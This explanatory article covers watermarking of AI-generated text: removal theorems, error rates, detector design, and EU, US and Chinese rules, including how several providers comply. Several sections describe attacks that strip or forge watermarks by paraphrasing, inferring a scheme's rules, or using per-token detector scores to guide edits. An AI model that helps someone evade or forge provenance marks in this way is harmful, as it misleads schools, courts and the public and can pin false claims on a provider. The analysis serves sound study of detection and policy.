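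- **Judging quality.** The attacker can tell whether a new answer to the prompt is as good as the original.
- **Varying the answer.** The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough, and a feasible number of them can lead to practically any other good answer.

If both conditions hold, an attacker can with high probability turn a marked answer into an unmarked one of at least equal quality. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme, and can use weaker models than the one that wrote the text.

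The result follows from the need for a low false positive rate. A detector that rarely flags unmarked text can flag only a small share of all the good answers to a prompt, so it will almost certainly miss a good answer picked at random. The theorem also applies to semantic watermarks, because the new answer doesn't have to mean the same as the old one. A student who wants a good grade, for example, can use any essay that would earn it.

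The first assumption is plausible for most everyday writing, since judging an essay is easier than writing one. The second is harder to verify, because nobody can map all the good answers to a prompt. In its favour, Zhang and colleagues point out that watermarking also depends on a large supply of good answers, since a provider could not mark the output if a prompt had only one. Their experiments also support the assumption for short texts. On a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, rewriting reduced the average green-list z-score from 6.2 to 1.6, too low to detect the watermark even at a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts to the rewritten ones.

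Weak watermarks are still possible, and they can identify text that people copy without much change, help developers keep AI output out of training data, and make cheating or mass-produced misinformation less convenient. The theorem changes little for today's token marks, since ordinary paraphrasing already defeats them. It matters more for semantic marks, because it gives reason to expect that a determined attacker will defeat them too.

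### Missed marks and false accusations

Mowshowitz replies that most people will not bother to remove a mark. Anyone can already run a draft through Pangram and keep revising until it passes as human, yet in his experience "approximately no one does". He thinks deliberately removing a mark is far worse than the original use of AI, because it shows the person knew that use was wrong. He counts it as a success for the watermark if a student rewrites the whole text in her own words.

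He is probably right about casual users, but his evidence is informal, and people who evade a detector are hard to notice. He also admits that a cheat could use a negative result as a defence. People also edit for many reasons other than evasion, and a writer who changes one word in four to suit her own style removes most of the mark without a paraphrasing tool.

Editing also makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written and marked, with a detector that has a 1% false positive rate. The detector wrongly flags 9 of the other 900 essays. If it detects 92% of the marked essays, 9 of the about 101 essays it flags are false positives. If the students who cheated swap a quarter of their words for synonyms and the detection rate falls to 17%, the detector flags only 17 marked essays, and more than a third of the 26 flagged essays are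 false positives.

Repeated testing raises the risk of a false flag. At a 1% false positive rate, an honest student who submits ten essays has nearly a 10% chance of at least one.

The actual false positive rate can also differ from the calculated one. Luan and colleagues ran detectors on a million unmarked texts at a nominal rate of 1 in 100,000, which should produce about 10 false positives. Their own detector produced 6 and the simplest green-list version produced 10, but a version that looks back four tokens produced 136. A school that relies on the calculated rate therefore needs evidence that somebody has checked it for that detector.

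Opinions differ on how much weight a positive result should have. Xiang Li, first author of the textGrain paper, told Fan that a watermark can serve only as a lead for further checks. Mowshowitz expects strong positives to be right about AI involvement almost every time, and thinks universities already demand too much proof for cases where nobody faces prison. But he is confident only about whether an AI processed the words, so the school would still have to find out what the student used it for.

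### Forgery

A forged mark can make a provider appear responsible for text its model never wrote. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich collected many answers from watermarked models, inferred the watermarks' approximate rules, and used them to write new text that carried the mark. According to MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024), the researchers tested five watermarks and succeeded about 80% of the time.

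Later designs are harder to copy in this way. ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* reports that the same attack worked much less well on Google's scheme, though the group had not adapted it to that scheme. Forgery also becomes harder when a scheme looks back at more tokens. Milis and colleagues found that attackers could forge most texts when it looked back two tokens, but at most 3% when it looked back three. However, a longer look-back lets each edit destroy more of the signal.

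A simpler forgery works against any mark that survives light editing. Someone inserts a name or a defamatory claim into text that a model wrote. The rest of the passage still tests positive, so the provider appears to have produced the claim.

### What a public detector would add

Providers have kept text detectors private partly for fear that attackers would use the results to guide their edits. Milis and colleagues measured how much the results would help attackers, depending on what the detector reveals. The table gives the success rates of attacks that rewrite the whole text, against the one-key version of each watermark.

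| Detector reveals | Aaronson's rule: removal | Aaronson's rule: forgery | Green list: removal | Green list: forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.4% | 0.0% | 90.1% | 0.4% |
| Yes or no | 81.4% | 0.6% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.9% | 20.8% | 100% | 78.6% |

A detector that answers only yes or no helps an attacker a little in removing the watermark and hardly at all in forging it. Publishing the score for every token would make forgery practical, and a single probability for the whole text would have much the same effect.

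To make detection public at lower risk, they propose a watermark with two keys, like the first TextSeal, and a public detector that uses only one of them. The two keys should give similar scores in genuine text. An attacker guided by the public detector raises or lowers the public key's score much more than the private key's. The provider, who holds both keys, can test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

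This catches many forgeries, but not all. When attackers knew about the second check and could see the public key's score for every token, almost all the forgeries they made by editing words passed the public detector. At their best setting, about 45% also passed the provider's checks. The same access raised the success rate of removing the watermark by rephrasing from 81% to 99%. Attackers who got only yes-or-no answers did about as well as they would have without a detector.

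The public detector is also weaker because it has only half the signal. After random edits to 20% of the words, it found 37.5% of marked texts, while the full detector found 73%. When it accepts a forgery, only the provider can show that the text is forged, so in a dispute over a defamatory message, the public would have to trust the company whose model is suspected of writing it.

Luan and colleagues address this problem of trust with VOW. An organisation can test a confidential document without showing it to the provider, and receives a cryptographic proof that the provider used the right key. The detector found 99.4% of unedited 200-token watermarked texts at a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. But the test reveals which tokens are green, which is enough to forge the mark. In an experiment, all 1,000 forged texts passed. Because the provider cannot see the submitted texts, it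 cannot use them to recognise a forger.

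## From the White House promises of 2023 to the EU marking duty of 2026

The first prominent political promises on watermarking covered audio and visual content but not text. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised mechanisms to "enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated", including "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". In its fact sheet the White House shortened "audio or visual content" to "content", which made the promise look broader than it was.

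The detailed terms narrowed the promise further. It covered only models more powerful than those already released, which included GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2, and only systems introduced after a company had developed its marking method. The terms set no deadline for developing one, so OpenAI did not break its promise by withholding its text watermark. The companies also promised tools for checking whether their systems had made a particular piece of content, and agreed that the mark need not identify the user.

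### Executive Order 14110 and NIST's report

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, did include text in its definition of watermarking. Section 4.5 gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on existing and possible methods for:

- authenticating content and tracking its origin;
- labelling synthetic content, for example with watermarks;
- detecting synthetic content;
- preventing AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent;
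- testing the software used for these purposes;
- auditing and maintaining synthetic content.

The department then had another 180 days to write guidance on authentication and detection. After that, the White House budget office was to tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate their own publications. Section 4.5 did not require any company to mark its output.

The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final report in November 2024 as AI 100-4, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*. It surveys watermarks, metadata, detectors and ways to test them, and concludes that no single technique is enough. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. NIST's report remains available as a reference but is not binding, and the planned instructions to agencies lost their legal basis. Nemecek and colleagues note that the work has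 not yet produced a test protocol specific enough to run.

### What Article 50 requires

The European Union made marking a legal duty. Article 50(2) of its AI Act applies to **providers**, meaning those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it in the EU or put it into service there under their own name. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text, including providers based outside the EU, must mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-generated. Article 50(4) separately requires organisations that use AI professionally to put visible labels on deepfakes and on some published text about matters of public interest.

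The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the four tests that a marking method must meet:

- **Effective:** it finds the provider's marks and lets people distinguish that provider's AI output from other content.
- **Reliable:** it does so accurately under normal conditions, across the kinds of content the system produces.
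- **Robust:** it still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** it works with other companies' systems and marking methods.

Today's text watermarks would fail a strict reading of the Act's robustness requirement, because ordinary paraphrasing removes them. But the Act requires only what is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art, and the Commission adds that this need not include methods that are still experimental. A provider can therefore argue that a token-level watermark is enough for now, although the provider must improve its method as the technology develops.

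The Act exempts systems from the marking duty to the extent that they help with standard editing. It also exempts systems that do not substantially change the user's material and systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. The Commission counts spelling corrections and translations as minor changes that need no mark. Summaries need one, as does rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning.

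The Commission also excludes source code from the duty, including comments that form an integral part of it. Nemecek and colleagues assumed that the duty covered code when they argued that weak marks there could leave a provider unable to meet its legal obligation. On the Commission's reading, that problem largely disappears for programs but remains for short factual answers and other predictable prose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning.

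A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For small and medium-sized firms the lower of the two amounts applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most others, and anyone affected can complain to them.

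The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and providers do not have to mark output from before August.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act lets providers choose their method. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026 after three rounds of consultation, is more specific. Signing is voluntary and adds no duties beyond those in the Act. Signatories can show compliance by following the Code, while other companies must prove that their own methods are adequate. The Commission expects those companies to compare their measures with the Code's and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

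About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission's list of 18 November has 266 signatories, but only 103 of them signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, though the Act still binds them if they offer their systems in the EU.

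Under the Code, most content should carry two layers of marking, signed metadata and a hidden watermark, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs no mark. A provider may also keep records of its output, the alternative that Aaronson had considered at OpenAI. The Code's first draft had required such records "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields.

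The 200-token threshold removes the hardest cases, but detectors still miss many longer texts. In Nemecek and colleagues' test of SynthID-Text, the detector found 39% of marked prose passages of 200 tokens at a false positive rate of 1%. At 400 tokens it found 56% to 59%. This detector used a simple average of the token scores, and a trained one might do better.

Signatories must also provide a detector, generally free, that gives understandable results and keeps no copy of the submitted content. By 2 February 2027, they must make their watermark detectors interoperable. They can do this with a standard way to query each detector, a publicly readable signpost in the content that helps others identify its mark, or a joint detection service.

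According to the law firm PLMJ, the Code limits watermark detection in free-form text to specialists because it is less reliable. This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's guidelines, which call for a means of detection for anyone who may encounter the content. Under the Code's restriction, a person who receives a suspicious email cannot check it and has to find a specialist with access. But the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both judged the Code adequate, so a signatory has good grounds for keeping its text detector restricted.

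### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google comply

Anthropic watermarks the text of 19 Claude models, from Opus 3 to the latest releases. It does so worldwide, in its own products and, for nearly all of these models, through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The company says it marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users cannot turn the watermark off. Because it works at the model level, it also marks translations, which the Commission would exempt.

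Anthropic's text detector remains in private preview. Eligible applicants include law enforcement, media organisations, independent researchers and selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the Act. Anyone can use a separate free tool to check a file for Anthropic's Content Credentials.

*OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes the narrower approach OpenAI chose in October 2026. The company planned to start marking text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex "over the coming weeks" for eligible EU users on all plans. It did not make marking a worldwide default and had not decided whether to do so later. OpenAI decides case by case who may use its detector.

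Customers who build on OpenAI's models through its API can turn on the watermark for selected models anywhere in the world. However, a company that uses an OpenAI model in its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU is itself a provider under the Act. It may rely on OpenAI's watermark, but it remains responsible for complying with the marking duty.

Google has marked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, well before the law required it. The technology news site InfoQ reports that Google also released code for its text watermark. Developers can use the code to mark and test text from their own models, but not to check whether Gemini wrote a passage. The released detector can return "uncertain" as well as "watermarked" or "unwatermarked", which reduces the pressure to accuse someone based on a borderline score.

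### What the law does not reach

Article 50 regulates AI systems, not the models inside them. A developer that only publishes a model's weights has no marking duty under this article, though the Commission encourages it to build marking into the model. Any person or company that turns those weights into a chatbot for the EU market becomes a provider and must mark the output, even if the chatbot is free and open-source.

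Anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls the software that chooses each token, so they can leave the watermark out. They can also use the model to paraphrase text from Claude or ChatGPT and remove its mark. Unmarked text would therefore remain easy to produce even if every large provider marked its output.

The visible labelling rules do not close this gap, because they exempt purely personal use. The Commission gives the example of a student who uses AI to write homework. The student's school may forbid this, but the AI Act does not require the student to disclose it. Online platforms that merely host AI content have no duty under the Act to preserve the marks, although the Commission strongly encourages it.

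### The reaction to Claude's mark

Google's text watermark attracted little attention in 2024, but Anthropic's, announced in August 2026, drew thousands of people into online arguments within days. Business Insider reported that some users were cancelling their subscriptions. A program on the code-sharing site GitHub that claimed to remove the mark got more than 10,000 stars in a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Analysts at the research firm Gartner, quoted by Information Age, expected the new rules to make it harder for people to present AI text as their own, and thought some workers might turn to AI tools their employers had not approved.

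Many users also feared that the watermark secretly identified them. Anthropic says it contains nothing that could reveal a user, an organisation or a conversation. Nemecek and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot confirm whether the mark identifies users. The published SynthID-Text method does not encode a user's identity, but a company could give each customer a different key. It could then identify the customer behind a text by testing which key matched, without adding anything more to the text. Other watermarks can carry a short hidden message, such as an account number.

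They conclude that no outside experiment can tell a shared key from individual ones, which may be too strong. If researchers used the ETH Zurich method to infer the watermark's rules from one account's text, and those rules also predicted the word choices in another account's text, this would suggest that the two accounts shared a key. But the method is weaker against SynthID-Text, and matching results from a few accounts could not rule out that someone else had a special key. An audit of the company's keys would be far better evidence.

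EU rules give users some protection. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should not process information about a text's creator for marking or detection, and a separate secret key for each customer would be hard to reconcile with that. This is a reason to doubt that Anthropic uses such keys, but it gives users no way to check.

Anthropic says that its watermark adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens. Outsiders can already check this by inspecting the text and the token counts, and users' tests have so far supported it. Outsiders cannot check the company's claim about the quality of Claude's writing in this way.

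Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies:

1. Companies should release matched marked and unmarked outputs, and offer a detector that reports a score instead of only yes or no.
2. They should disclose the watermark's settings, including whether they switch it off for predictable text and how much output this affects.
3. Accredited auditors should inspect how companies manage their keys. Detectors should have published error rates, and people should be able to dispute a result without depending on the company alone.
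4. Regulators and researchers should agree on a common test protocol, with separate results for each language and type of content.
5. Providers should offer a common way to submit a text and receive a scored answer from each company's detector.

A company could do the first two on its own. Matched outputs would take little work to produce and would address the most common complaint. A public score is riskier, because attackers can use it to remove or forge the mark, as Meta's researchers showed. Giving scores only to accredited testers, which Nemecek and colleagues also suggest, would avoid much of that risk.

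The Code's interoperability deadline in February 2027 partly addresses the fifth remedy, but the Code does not require accredited audits. Without them, someone who disputes a positive result still has to rely largely on the company that holds the key.

### China and the US states

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, rely mainly on visible labels. Services that generate text must place a notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. Generated files must also carry metadata with the provider's name and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage hidden watermarks but do not require them, so a paragraph copied without its notice may carry no trace of its origin.

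The Chinese rules go further than Article 50 in other respects. Platforms must check files for the metadata and label posts as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of it, depending on the evidence. The rules forbid people to remove or forge labels maliciously, or to supply tools for doing so. A user may ask a provider for content without a visible label. The provider must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months, which creates the kind of link to a user that Claude's critics feared.

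California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure, let users add a visible one and offer the public a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A later law, AB 853, postponed the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 took effect.

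AB 853 also addresses downloadable models, which the EU rule largely does not cover. From 1 January 2027, it bars sites that host model weights or source code from knowingly offering a generative system that does not add the required disclosures. This could make image generators that don't mark their output harder to find in California, but it does not cover text or affect copies people already have.

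Other state laws require disclosure of AI in particular situations. Utah's law, in force since May 2024, requires businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if they clearly ask. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose computer-generated performers in advertisements they know contain them. Neither law requires a hidden mark in text.
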